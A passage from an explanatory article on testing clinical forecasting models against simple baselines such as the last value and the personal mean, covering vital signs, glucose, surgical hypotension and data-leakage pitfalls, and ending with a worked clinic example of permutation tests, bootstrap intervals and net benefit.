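| Oxygen saturation (%) | 1.51 | 1.30 | 14% | 2.05 | 1.76 | 14% |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 12.86 | 10.71 | 17% | 14.29 | 11.97 | 16% |
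| Temperature (°F) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 17% | 0.63 | 0.54 | 14% |

The model beat the last value on every vital sign in both places, and the test was large enough to rule out luck. But the comparison left out the patient's own average, and combining that average with the last value could explain the whole gain. The best mix of the two has a squared error (1 + ρ)/2 times that of the last value alone, where ρ is the correlation between the last reading and the one being forecast. The mix reduces the typical error by 11% when ρ is 0.6 and by 16% when ρ is 0.4. Correlations between about 0.35 and 0.65 would account for every reduction in the table, and they are plausible for readings several hours apart.

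Boosted trees, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, used only statistical summaries of each patient's past measurements and came close to the neural process in accuracy. On average, the neural process's errors were 2.25% lower in London and 2.99% lower in Boston. In the Boston data, the two methods were about equally accurate when forecasting a full day ahead.

Ross and colleagues also ranked patients by the model's predicted probability that all five vital signs would stay normal. Of the top five patients each day, 88% in London and 39% in Boston stayed in the normal range, 2.2 and 3.2 times the rate for patients chosen at random. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat, and boosted trees trained directly on this outcome did about as well, at 90% and 38%.

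### Blood glucose over 30 minutes

The evidence is stronger for blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. Many patients wear a sensor that takes a reading about every five minutes, and insulin pumps can use short-term forecasts to adjust the dose. Researchers in this field are also better than most at comparing models with simple forecasts. According to *MetaboNet* (2026), a recent consensus recommends comparing every model with the last value, a straight line through recent readings, and a regression on the last three readings. *Glucose-ML* (2025), a collection of datasets, includes the first two of these comparisons.

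*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared eight forecasting methods on public data from patients with insulin pumps. Six were trained models, and five of those also used insulin and carbohydrate records.

| Forecast, 30 minutes ahead | RMSE (mg/dL) | Change from last value |
|---|---|---|
| GluForecast, the researchers' own transformer | 19.95 | −24% |
| LSTM, a smaller neural network | 20.06 | −24% |
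| UniTS, pretrained on many kinds of time series | 20.44 | −22% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 20.84 | −21% |
| Gluformer, a transformer using glucose only | 21.97 | −16% |
| Ridge regression on the last two hours | 22.03 | −16% |
| Last value | 26.28 | 0% |
| Straight line through the last 15 minutes | 30.60 | +16% |

Unlike the gains for vital signs, these gains are too large to come from mixing the last value with an average. If glucose readings have a standard deviation of about 60 mg/dL, the last value's RMSE of 26.28 implies a correlation of 0.90 between readings 30 minutes apart. The best mix would then have an RMSE of 25.6, far above the models' errors. The models must be using something else, most likely the direction and speed of recent changes. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, achieved two-thirds of the best model's improvement.

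*From Prediction to Practice* (2026) found similar margins. In one of its patient groups, the best model's RMSE was lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value, by 30% at 30 minutes and 21% at 60 minutes.

The straight line did better than the transformer when glucose turned out to be very low, which is when a forecast matters most. Jeffries and colleagues suggest that trained models may not generalise well to such readings. But they selected these cases by the outcome, which favours a forecast that often predicts extreme values. A straight line that wrongly predicted many lows would not be penalised here, because its false alarms would be counted in other glucose ranges. To compare the forecasts as warnings, researchers would also have to count the false alarms.

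The last value is harder to beat for some groups of patients than for others. *GlucoAgent* (2026) reports that the last-value forecast's RMSE at 30 minutes ranges from 13.65 to 24.95 mg/dL across ten datasets. A model with an RMSE of 18 mg/dL would beat the last value in six of these datasets and lose to it in four. *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction*, an audit that rebuilt eight published models, found that errors were higher for people whose glucose was less often in the target range, which is one reason for such differences. The models also generalised only to a limited extent to datasets with different patterns of diabetes management.

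### Blood pressure during surgery

Published models of low blood pressure during surgery look even more successful. *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse* (2026) cites AUCs of 0.92 for the Hypotension Prediction Index and 0.94 for a newer neural network. Low pressure usually means a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute, so the obvious baseline is how close the current pressure is to 65.

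Chaari, Winski and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*. They used a neural network to predict from 20 seconds of the pressure waveform whether an episode of hypotension would begin within the next five minutes. The baseline used only the average pressure over the same 20 seconds. The last two columns show the share of episodes each method caught when it gave a false alarm in 20% of the cases without an episode.

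| Patients | AUC, network | AUC, current pressure | Caught, network | Caught, current pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 in Stockholm | 0.644 | 0.619 | 39% | 40% |
| 438 in Seoul, similar operations | 0.803 | 0.785 | 66% | 63% |
| 1,526 in Seoul, other operations | 0.806 | 0.798 | 67% | 66% |

The network's AUC was higher by 0.01 to 0.03, but in Stockholm it caught slightly fewer episodes. The AUCs were far below 0.92. Chaari and colleagues explain that the developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index counted a moment as free of low pressure only if the pressure was above 75 mmHg. This excluded the hardest cases, such as a patient at 68 mmHg who might recover or get worse. In Stockholm, nearly half of the periods without an episode had a pressure between 65 and 75 mmHg.

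The commercial program has a similar problem in practice. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared its pop-up warnings with plain pressure alarms in 91 patients. The pop-ups gave no more warning time than an alarm set at 72 or 73 mmHg. Low pressure followed 56% of the pop-ups and about 27% of those alarms, but a pop-up appears only after the program's risk score has stayed high for 40 seconds. When the researchers made the pressure alarms wait 40 seconds too, the differences largely disappeared.

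A longer history may be more useful than a detailed waveform. In *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, Zhao (2026) forecast how far and for how long blood pressure would be below 65 mmHg over the next 15 minutes. Each forecast was an upper estimate that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. Lower scores are better, and underestimates were penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates.

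| Forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | 4.46 |
| Current shortfall continues, with a correction learned from the training data | 2.90 |
| Boosted trees using only the latest pressure | 2.54 |
| Boosted trees using 30 minutes of pressure, age and sex | 2.20 |

The last model's loss is 24% lower than the persistence forecast's, but persistence is a weak baseline here because it makes the same forecast for patients at 66 and 95 mmHg, neither of whom has a shortfall yet. Compared with the model that uses only the latest pressure, the reduction is 13%. This is still worthwhile, and it suggests that Chaari and colleagues' small gains may partly reflect how little history their network received.

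Better forecasts still produced poor alarms. With a limit on false alarms, Zhao's best alert rule caught 96 of 589 episodes (16%), and only 14% of its alerts were correct. Persistence caught at most 2%, but it had little chance of catching more because it gives the same score to every patient whose pressure is still normal. An alarm set at 72 mmHg would have been a fairer comparison.

### A digital twin in intensive care

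A digital twin is a model of one individual that takes in that person's new data as they arrive. In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one on 140,473 stays in American intensive care units. It forecasts whether a vital sign will cross the average of the training data within the next 6 to 24 hours. This threshold is statistical, so crossing it doesn't necessarily signal a medical emergency. They tested the twin on four vital signs over three periods and compared it with several baselines.

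| Baseline | Patients | Result for the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Its own forecast from hour 6 of the stay | Test patients | Better in 12 of 12 comparisons |
| Last measured value | Test patients | Better in 11 of 12 |
| Boosted trees | Validation patients | Worse in 3 of 12, better in none |
| Its own forecast from hour 6 of the stay | Second database | Better in 8 of 9 |
| Last measured value | Second database | Better in 1 of 9, worse in 2 |

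The forecast from hour 6 is the easiest baseline to beat, because it is up to 24 hours older than the forecast it is compared with. Beating it shows that new measurements help, but a nurse can get much of the same benefit by reading the latest value from the monitor. The twin's median gain in AUC over the last-value baseline was 0.044 among the test patients. That gain mostly disappeared in the second database, where the researchers used the twin without retraining it. The last-value baseline has an advantage there because it has no weights that could be wrong for a new hospital.

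Li and colleagues report all of this openly, which seems to be rare. In a review they cite, only two of 149 studies of human digital twins mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

### What the successful forecasts have in common

The clearest successes are forecasts of instrument readings, which usually have less random error than questionnaire answers. But objective measurements do not guarantee success, as the digital twin's results in the second database show. In sepsis forecasting, *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found that adding clinical values to the hour of the stay and the number of measurements raised the AUC by only 0.018. Objective measurements are not always necessary either, since DeMasi's companion study predicted students' energy ratings slightly better than their averages did.

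Rapid change also gives a model more room to improve on the last value. Across nine of the datasets in *GlucoAgent*, the last-value forecast's error was 2.5 to 4.4 times as large at 90 minutes as at 15. But the changes must be predictable. Blood pressure during surgery can fall within minutes, yet Chaari and colleagues' network barely improved on the current pressure. A strong correlation between successive values does not help by itself, because combining the last value with the average then barely improves the forecast. Glucose models do much better because a rise or fall tends to continue for a while.

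Meals, insulin and exercise all affect glucose, but data on them contributed little to the models' success in Jeffries and colleagues' comparison. The best model had an RMSE of 20.66 with glucose readings alone and 19.95 with insulin and carbohydrates added, so about 89% of its improvement over the last value came from past glucose. One reason may be that patients log meals only a few times a day at best. Calzavara, Prendin and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Evaluating the Effect of Input Features on Deep Learning Models*. All the inputs together reduced the RMSE of their most improved model from 21.02 to 18.63. Activity data helped most during exercise, when they reduced the RMSE from 28.72 to 24.7. Even so, the researchers consider the likely clinical benefit limited.

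Many readings per patient make it easier to learn such patterns, and the patients in the antibiotic study had about 80 to 160 heart-rate readings per admission. The networks in Mannheim had plenty of clinical data too, but did not consistently beat a one-line rule. In the TADPOLE challenge, models beat the baselines on diagnosis and ventricle volume even though visits were months apart. A few measurements of a steady decline can be more useful than thousands of readings that do little to predict the next change.

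## Data splits and scores that flatter a model

A model that does no better than a simple forecast can still get an excellent published score if the test is faulty. Most of the common faults make models look better than they are, although a few make them look worse.

### Recognising the patient

Many studies have several records from each patient and divide the records at random, so most patients end up in both the training and the test data. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2, so walking speed is a poor guide to the disease. But a model trained on nine of each person's ten records can diagnose the tenth perfectly, because everyone in the training data who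 walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second, for example, is healthy. The model has only learned to recognise these four people by their speeds, which doesn't help it diagnose anyone else.

When the outcome is a repeated symptom score, a model that identifies patients can forecast each patient's usual level. Its R² then approaches the intraclass correlation, even if its predictors are unrelated to changes within patients.

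In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) estimated symptom severity from 5,875 voice recordings of 42 people with Parkinson's disease. An elastic net had an R² of 0.105 when they split the recordings at random into training and test sets, but −0.037 with a patient-disjoint split, in which no patient appears in both sets. By a rough calculation, always guessing the training patients' average would score about −0.05 on the patient-disjoint split, because that average leaves out the patients being tested. The model was therefore about as good as guessing the average, though 42 patients are too few to show that voices contain no information about severity.

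The effect can be much larger. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, cut brain recordings into segments of a few seconds and trained models to detect schizophrenia. In a dataset of 28 people, boosted trees were 97% accurate when segments from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 65% accurate when they could not. A large pretrained model's accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. They also found this overlap in 41 of 95 published studies.

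*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. The researchers trained a classifier only to tell people apart, without showing it any diagnoses. They then looked up the diagnosis of each person it picked, and those diagnoses separated depressed from healthy people perfectly. A test on patients absent from the training data still gave an AUC of 0.94, so the recordings probably contained a real signal as well.

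Splitting by patient number does not always keep training data out of the test set. In one dataset of wrist movements, *IMU-Bench* (2026) found that the data for test participant 48 were an exact copy of the data for training participant 46. Every model did best on this participant, with 88% to 100% of clips correct, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five test participants.

### An audit of intensive care records

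Andrew Hendel measured the effect of patient overlap in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*. He trained two models to forecast, from a patient's record at a given hour, whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours, and tested them on the same hours. One model's training data included other hours from the test patients, while the other's came entirely from different patients. Both training sets had the same number of hours followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and the same number that were not. Hendel repeated this 200 times and varied how the models handled missing measurements. The table shows the average AUCs in one of the two hospital systems.

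| Missing measurements | Overlapping patients | Disjoint patients |
|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.923 | 0.741 |
| Last value carried forward for up to six hours | 0.849 | 0.697 |
| Not filled in | 0.742 | 0.697 |

Carrying the last value forward seems to raise the AUC by 0.18 when the training and test sets share patients, but the gain is only 0.04 when they share none. A researcher who chose the method using the first test would overestimate its benefit about fourfold.

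Laboratory tests are often many hours apart, so carrying a result forward repeats the exact same value from one hour to the next, which helps identify the patient. Hendel checked this by training a classifier to decide whether two records came from the same patient. Its AUC was 0.916 with unfilled values and 0.993 with carried-forward ones.

Overlap did not inflate the score when the training data included only a patient's earlier hours for which the 12-hour outcome was already known. The AUC was 0.007 lower than when no patient appeared in both the training and test data, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But none of those earlier hours had been followed by sepsis within 12 hours, so recognising the patient could hardly have helped. The result might differ for a condition that recurs, such as seizures.

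### Inputs from after the forecast time

A model can also look accurate because one of its inputs did not exist at the forecast time. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports this mistake in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was supposed to use only data from the first 48 hours of a stay, but an earlier version also received the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge. The developers also removed diagnosis codes, because hospitals usually assign these at discharge and the records give no time for them.

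*OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancer will become resistant to a drug, had two inputs based partly on samples taken after the forecast time. Removing those samples reduced the AUC from 0.92 to chance. The fall was so large partly because nearly every patient's cancer eventually progressed, which left little to predict. With a better-defined outcome, the AUC within a single data source was 0.60, which was not clearly above chance.

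The benchmark now automatically builds the inputs twice, once in the normal way and once after deleting every record from after the forecast time, and checks that the two versions are identical. This catches faulty inputs that nobody has noticed, but only if the dates are right. A blood test may be dated before the forecast even though its result arrived afterwards. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend reconstructing what was visible at the forecast time. In Mannheim, using only earlier physiological data removed nearly all of the network's small gain.

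Some inputs are available in time for the forecast but reveal the diagnosis. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package that checks for leaks, gives the example of a drug prescribed because of the disease. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5% without such inputs. Adding the measurements that define the disease raised accuracy to 98.75–100%, because the models could then reconstruct the diagnostic rule.

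### Preprocessing that uses the test data

Researchers usually prepare their data before training, for example by rescaling the predictors or choosing the most promising ones. If they use the whole dataset for this, information from the test data reaches the model. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of such faults by running correct and faulty versions of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets, from medicine and elsewhere. The table shows how much some of the faults raised the AUC on average. The last row comes from a different group of datasets.

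| Cases | Rescaling with all data | Oversampling before the split | Best of 10 random seeds | Settings chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.247 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.177 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | – | 0.005 | 0.039 |

Rescaling the data before the split hardly matters, because it doesn't use the outcomes and a few extra cases barely change an average. Oversampling, which copies cases from the rarer group to balance the data, is far worse before the split because copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets.

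The reassuring result for rescaling may not hold for repeated measurements. Suppose a patient's score is 10 for six months and 4 for the next six. Subtracting the whole year's average of 7 turns the early scores into +3. Since the deviations add up to zero over the year, a long run of positive values means lower scores are coming.

Choosing predictors by their relation to the outcome is especially risky when there are far more predictors than patients. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity from 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease. Even if none of the measurements were related to the disease, about 22 would have a p-value below 0.001 by chance. Those 22 would seem to predict the disease in the same 59 people, regardless of which people were later held out for testing. Choosing predictors from everyone's data gave an AUC of 0.998, while choosing them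 within each training set gave 0.711. Selecting the most variable measurements without looking at the diagnoses did not inflate the AUC.

### Reporting the best of many models

Even with a perfect split, the highest of many test scores is partly luck. Suppose researchers test ten useless models on 25 patients with a condition and 25 without it. Each model's AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the ten AUCs will average about 0.63.

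The random-seed column in Roth's table mostly shows this kind of luck. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so no seed is better than another in general, and the bias nearly disappears with 10,000 cases. The size of the bias is uncertain, because in another of Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests. Choosing settings on the test data still adds 0.039 with 10,000 cases, but not all of that is bias, because Roth compared the chosen setting with one picked at random, and some settings really are better than others.

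When a researcher tries several models and reports the best one, a significance test corrects for that search only if it repeats the whole search. One common test shuffles the diagnoses among patients many times and checks how often a model does as well on the shuffled data. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies in which the predictors had no relation to the diagnosis and the researcher chose the best of eight models. The test gave a significant result in 6 of 25 simulated studies when it reran only the winning model, and in 1 of 25 when it repeated the whole search. Alve also found that counting each of a patient's records as independent evidence gave a false positive in 70% to 80% of simulations.

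### Scores without a baseline

Alve also used phone data to detect depression among 38 students in the StudentLife study, seven of whom were depressed. The chosen model identified one of those seven and correctly classified 29 of the other 31. Its accuracy was 79%, lower than the 82% that would have come from calling every student "not depressed". Alve reports that the model's AUC of 0.64 was not clearly above chance (p = 0.17).

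A correlation can hide a failure even more completely, because it does not measure the size of the errors. Forecasts that are always 10 points too high correlate perfectly with the scores.

For sepsis, the most informative baseline in Hendel's audit used only the hour of the stay and how often staff had recently taken each measurement, without the values themselves. Its AUC on new patients was 0.761, and adding the clinical values raised this to 0.779. Because the hour of the stay alone scored 0.728, an AUC of 0.779 doesn't by itself show that the model detects early signs of sepsis in the body. The added values came only from the current hour, so earlier results and trends might contribute more.

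### Comparisons that are unfair to the model

A baseline has an unfair advantage if it uses future values. Including the tested day in the personal mean was enough to explain why DeMasi and colleagues' regression models seemed worse than the mean. The advantage is small for a stable patient but large when the patient's usual level changes, because the mean of the test period already reflects the change.

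Researchers make this unfair comparison when they apply the usual R² formula to one patient's test period, because the formula uses that period's mean as the reference. A negative R² for a single patient therefore doesn't prove that a model is worse than the personal mean.

A baseline can also receive information that the model lacks. In *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, the simple forecasts used the users' earlier answers, but the random forest did not. To test whether machine learning can improve on a person's history, the researchers would have to give the forest that history too.

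### Matching the split to the use

A patient-disjoint split can understate a model's performance. Saeb and colleagues recommended such splits for diagnosis, but one of their reviewers, Max Little, argued that patients can differ so much that removing one from the training data also removes patterns the model needs. The lower score might then come from poor training rather than from the loss of a shortcut. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the debate.

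*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) proposes a direct test for the shortcut. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses among patients, giving all of a patient's records the same new diagnosis, and then split the records at random. If a model still predicts these meaningless diagnoses well, it must be recognising patients.

But Little's objection does not justify a random split for a tool that will diagnose new patients. Their records won't be in the training data either, so a model that does badly on patients it wasn't trained on will do badly in the clinic.

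The objection is much stronger for a tool that will follow known patients. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, wrote that such a tool may adapt to each patient and that its test should leave out future measurements instead of whole patients. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), which estimates blood pressure from a sensor on the finger, argues that whether patient overlap counts as a leak depends on what the researchers claim. It reports results for both kinds of split.

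A random split is still wrong for known patients because, as Saeb and colleagues replied, it lets the model use later knowledge of the patient's condition. Suppose the correlation between a patient's scores is 0.5 after one day and halves with each further day. The best forecast from past scores has a skill of 0.25 against the patient's mean, while an estimate that uses the scores from the day before and the day after has a skill of 0.40. A model with the date among its predictors can interpolate in this way when a random split leaves the neighbouring days in the training data. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns of a similar problem within a single brain recording, where neighbouring segments share slow drifts, and recommends holding out whole blocks or sessions.

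For known patients, the model should therefore be tested on later records than it was trained on, and the baseline should be the mean of the same patient's earlier records. The model may still identify the patient from the data, but predicting the patient's usual level gives no advantage over the baseline, which already predicts it.

| Patients the tool will serve | Records for the test | Baseline |
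|---|---|---|
| New patients without past scores | Patients absent from the training data | Population mean |
| Patients in the training data | Their later records | Forecasts from their own earlier records |
| New patients who have begun to supply scores | Later records of patients absent from the training data | Forecasts from their own earlier records |

The last row combines a patient-disjoint split with a test that runs forward in time, as Goldenholz and colleagues did when testing their seizure forecasts on new patients.

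## A step-by-step test against simple forecasts

Anyone whose records include dates can compare a model with simple forecasts, and the code is short. Most of the work is deciding how to make the comparison before seeing the results, because a researcher who decides afterward can usually find some comparison that the model wins.

In this invented example, a clinic's patients rate their symptoms from 0 to 20 every Sunday, and their phones record movement and sleep. The clinic wants to call patients who are likely to have a bad week, and to know whether the phone data would improve its forecasts.

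### What to decide first

Before training anything, the clinic should write down

- who will get forecasts (here, current patients with at least ten past scores);
- the forecast time (8 pm on Sunday, after the patient has filled in the questionnaire);
- the horizon (the score seven days later);
- the error measure (RMSE, calculated for each patient);
- the smallest gain that would justify using the model.

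A study with several error measures should also state whether the model must beat the simple forecast on all of them, as the five-model seizure study did.

The clinic then divides its records by date. It trains the model and chooses every setting using the earlier records, then runs the test once on the later ones.

### The procedure

```
for each patient in the test:
    for each forecast time T in the test period:
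        past = everything on record at T
        outcome = the score seven days after T

        population mean = average score in the training data
        personal mean   = average of the patient's past scores
        last value      = the patient's latest score
        moving average  = average of the latest k scores
        mix             = personal mean + w * (last value - personal mean)
        regression      = a + b*(personal mean) + c*(last value)
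                            + d*(moving average)
        model           = forecast from past scores and phone data

        store the squared error of every forecast

    gain[patient] = RMSE of the chosen baseline - RMSE of the model

report the mean, median and spread of the gains

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw as many patients as there are, with replacement
    store the average of their gains
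interval = the middle 95% of the stored averages

repeat 10,000 times:
    give each patient's gain a random sign
    store the average
p-value = share of stored averages at least as large as the real one
```

The training data determine the window k, the weight w and the regression's coefficients. The regression uses only past scores, so it can learn any useful mix of level and recent change without the phone data.

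The clinic should also run the six simple forecasts on the last few months of the training period and use the most accurate as the main baseline. It is hard to guess which that will be, since it varied across the seven datasets in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*. Choosing it from the test results would give the baseline the benefit of luck, just as reporting the best of ten models does for a model. The report should still show the errors of all six forecasts.

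### Scoring the same cases

The model and the baselines must forecast the same weeks, which is difficult when phone data are missing. If the model skips those weeks and a baseline doesn't, their scores aren't comparable, especially since patients may be more likely to leave their phones uncharged when they are unwell. The clinic could drop those weeks for both, but it is more realistic to use the baseline's forecast when the model can't make one, as a tool in clinical use would have to.

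The same rule applies to cross-validation. *Lesion site and therapy time predict responses to a therapy for anomia* studied a treatment for word-finding difficulties after a stroke. The researchers compared their models with an "empty" model that predicted the average response for everyone. They repeated tenfold cross-validation 1,000 times, dividing the data identically for every model so that they could compare the errors in pairs. Because all 1,000 repetitions reused the same patients, an ordinary paired test would have greatly overstated the evidence, so the researchers added a permutation test.

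The pseudocode averages gains in points (the user lift of earlier sections) because skill scores become unstable for steady patients. Suppose the model raises one patient's mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers another's from 25 to 16. Their skill scores are −3 and 0.36, which average −1.32. In RMSE, the first patient loses 0.32 points and the second gains 1.00, for an average gain of 0.34. Each patient's skill score is still worth reporting, but the median summarizes these scores better than the mean.

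### Eight patients

Suppose the clinic runs a pilot with eight patients and gets these gains, in points of RMSE:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The average gain is 0.1 points, but the model improved forecasts for only three patients and worsened them for four. The median gain is −0.05, and without patient 6 the average falls to −0.014.

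The sign-flip test, a kind of permutation test, measures how easily chance could produce an average of 0.1. If the model were no better or worse than the baseline, a patient's gain of 0.3 could just as easily have been a loss of 0.3. Eight patients have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs, few enough to check all of them rather than a random sample.

The real gains add up to 0.8, and their absolute values add up to 2.0. A combination therefore reaches 0.8 only if the absolute values of the gains given a minus sign add up to 0.6 or less. Patient 6, whose gain was 0.9, must then have a plus sign, as in 128 of the 256 combinations. Of these 128, 84 reach 0.8. The p-value is 84/256, or 0.33, so the pilot provides practically no evidence that the model is better on average.

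The test assumes that gains and losses of the same size are equally likely when the model has no advantage. An unfair baseline can break this assumption. For example, nearly everyone had a small loss when the personal mean included the day being tested. The test also needs enough patients. With only four, the p-value can't go below 1/16, even if the model helps all of them.

### Why to resample whole patients

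A confidence interval shows how large or small the true average gain might be. The bootstrap estimates one by drawing new groups of patients from the original group. In a draw of eight, patient 6 might appear three times or not at all. The middle 95% of all possible draws have average gains between −0.10 and 0.36.

Drawing individual weeks instead of patients would usually make the interval too narrow, because a model that does well for a patient one week tends to do well for the same patient the next. If each patient has 100 forecasts and the gains on any two have a correlation of 0.1, treating them as independent makes the interval about 3.3 times too narrow.

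*When Copying Is Hard to Beat* sets a good example by drawing 2,000 new samples of its 539 test patients, keeping all of a patient's days and items together, and using the same samples for every forecast. An earlier version sampled pairs of days instead, which ignored the similarity between days of the same patient's stay.

With only eight patients, even the patient-level bootstrap interval is too narrow, because eight people don't capture enough of the variation between patients. The usual interval for a small sample's average, based on the t distribution, is −0.21 to 0.41. It isn't ideal for such lopsided gains either, but its greater width is more realistic.

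### The smallest worthwhile gain

If the interval includes zero, the study has not shown a gain, but there may still be one. To conclude that a model offers no worthwhile gain, the clinic has to decide the smallest gain that would be worthwhile, and the whole interval has to lie below it. The table uses a threshold of 0.3 points.

| 95% interval for the average gain | Is there a gain? | Is it worthwhile? |
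|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | Yes | Unclear |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | Yes | No |
| −0.10 to 0.15 | Not shown | No |
| −0.21 to 0.41 (the eight patients) | Not shown | Unclear |

The pilot is therefore inconclusive. If gains vary as much among other patients as among these eight, the clinic would need about 53 patients to estimate the average gain to within 0.1 points.

The threshold has to be set before the pilot because the results could otherwise support almost any conclusion. Someone who disliked the model could choose a threshold of 0.5 afterwards and claim that the study had ruled out a worthwhile gain. Fracarolli and Riezler did not set a threshold in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, and they caution that a "non-significant interval is not evidence of equality". For data from before the previous form's reference time, their interval for the gain in macro-F1 had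 an upper limit of 0.0008. If they had decided in advance that any gain below 0.001 was too small to matter, they could have concluded that the network offered no worthwhile gain on that measure.

The clinic can set the threshold by working backwards from its decisions, since no formula gives it. It can use past scores to construct artificial forecasts with a chosen skill, then count how many phone calls would go to different patients. To simulate a skill of s against the personal mean, it takes each patient's mean and adds s times the patient's actual deviation from it, plus random noise with a variance of s(1 − s) times the within-patient variance. If a skill of 0.05 would change one call in 200, a model with that skill isn't worth building.

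The threshold should also depend on the burden of collecting the data. A clinic might accept a tiny gain from adding the day of the week, which takes no effort to record, but not from adding data from a watch that patients must charge every night. Measurement error limits how much even a perfect model can gain, so the threshold must be within that limit.

A statistically significant gain can fall well below any sensible threshold. In DeMasi and colleagues' companion study, the significant gain on energy ratings averaged 0.048 points on a nine-point scale, with individual students' results ranging from a loss of 0.169 points to a gain of 0.575. A student near the top of that range might find the forecasts useful, even though the average student would hardly notice the difference.

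The same is true of patient 6 in the pilot. A gain of 0.9 could be luck, or the phone data could suit this person unusually well. More weeks of data from the same patient would help distinguish the two. The clinic could also test a rule that starts everyone on the baseline and switches a patient to the model once the model has been more accurate for, say, ten weeks. That rule is a new forecasting method, so its score should come only from the weeks after each switch.

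### Adding the predictors in groups

If the model beats the simple forecasts, the clinic will want to know which data were responsible. It should start with a version of the model that uses only past scores, then add the calendar, the phone data and any other group of data one at a time, retraining and testing after each addition. It should use the same kind of model throughout, because if the baseline is a linear regression and the full model is a random forest, part of the difference may come from the forest's ability to fit curves.

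The order in which the clinic adds groups of data affects the result when the groups overlap. Suppose past scores alone give an RMSE of 4.60, adding phone data gives 4.50, adding watch data instead gives 4.51, and adding both gives 4.49. Whichever group the clinic adds first will seem to provide nearly all the improvement. Removing either group from the full model raises the RMSE by at most 0.02, but removing both raises it by 0.11, so the clinic needs only one of them.

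### Planting a signal

A model can fail because the predictors contain nothing useful or because the method couldn't have found anything. To tell these apart, the clinic can add an artificial predictor with a known amount of information and see whether the model benefits. For each forecast, this predictor is

r × (outcome − baseline forecast) ÷ (standard deviation of those differences) + √(1 − r²) × random number,

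where the random numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The predictor then has a correlation of about r with the part of the outcome that the baseline misses. It uses the outcome, so it is a deliberate leak, and the clinic must delete it afterwards.

The natural choice is a signal just large enough to produce a worthwhile gain. If the baseline has an RMSE of 5.0 and the smallest worthwhile gain is 0.3, a suitable model should reach 4.7, which requires r = √(1 − (4.7 ÷ 5.0)²), or 0.34. The clinic should repeat the analysis with many sets of random numbers and count how often it detects a gain. If it does so in 90% of runs, a failure with the real predictors is informative, but at 20% the analysis would usually miss a worthwhile gain even if the phone data could provide one.

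A separate regression for each patient would probably fail this check. By the break-even formula, a regression with ten predictors and 30 days of data needs an R² of about 0.36 to match the patient's mean, but the planted signal supplies only 0.12.

The opposite check is to shuffle the outcomes, which destroys any real relation to the predictors. *A longitudinal study of changes in depressive symptoms and risk factors* did this 1,000 times and compared the model's real F1 score with the shuffled ones. This tests whether the model beats chance, which is easier than beating a forecast of each patient's usual level. The study also reused the settings tuned on the real outcomes, which gives the real score a slight advantage over the shuffled ones.

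### A better forecast can still be useless

Suppose the model forecasts the probability of a bad week, and the clinic phones any patient whose forecast risk is 20% or more. If every forecast lies between 2% and 15%, the model could have a much better Brier score than forecasts that use each patient's own event rate, yet the clinic would never phone anyone.

Net benefit measures the value of the decisions instead. It starts from the decision threshold, which expresses how the clinic weighs mistakes. Phoning at a risk of 20% means accepting up to four unnecessary calls for each useful one, so an unnecessary call does a quarter as much harm as a useful call does good. For a threshold t,

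net benefit = share of cases correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × t ÷ (1 − t).

The usual comparisons are with flagging everyone and with flagging no one, which has a net benefit of zero. The table adds a rule that uses only each patient's own recent rate of bad weeks. In this example, 100 of 1,000 patient-weeks are bad.

| Policy | Calls | Bad weeks caught | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
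| Phone no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone everyone | 1,000 | 100 | −0.1250 |
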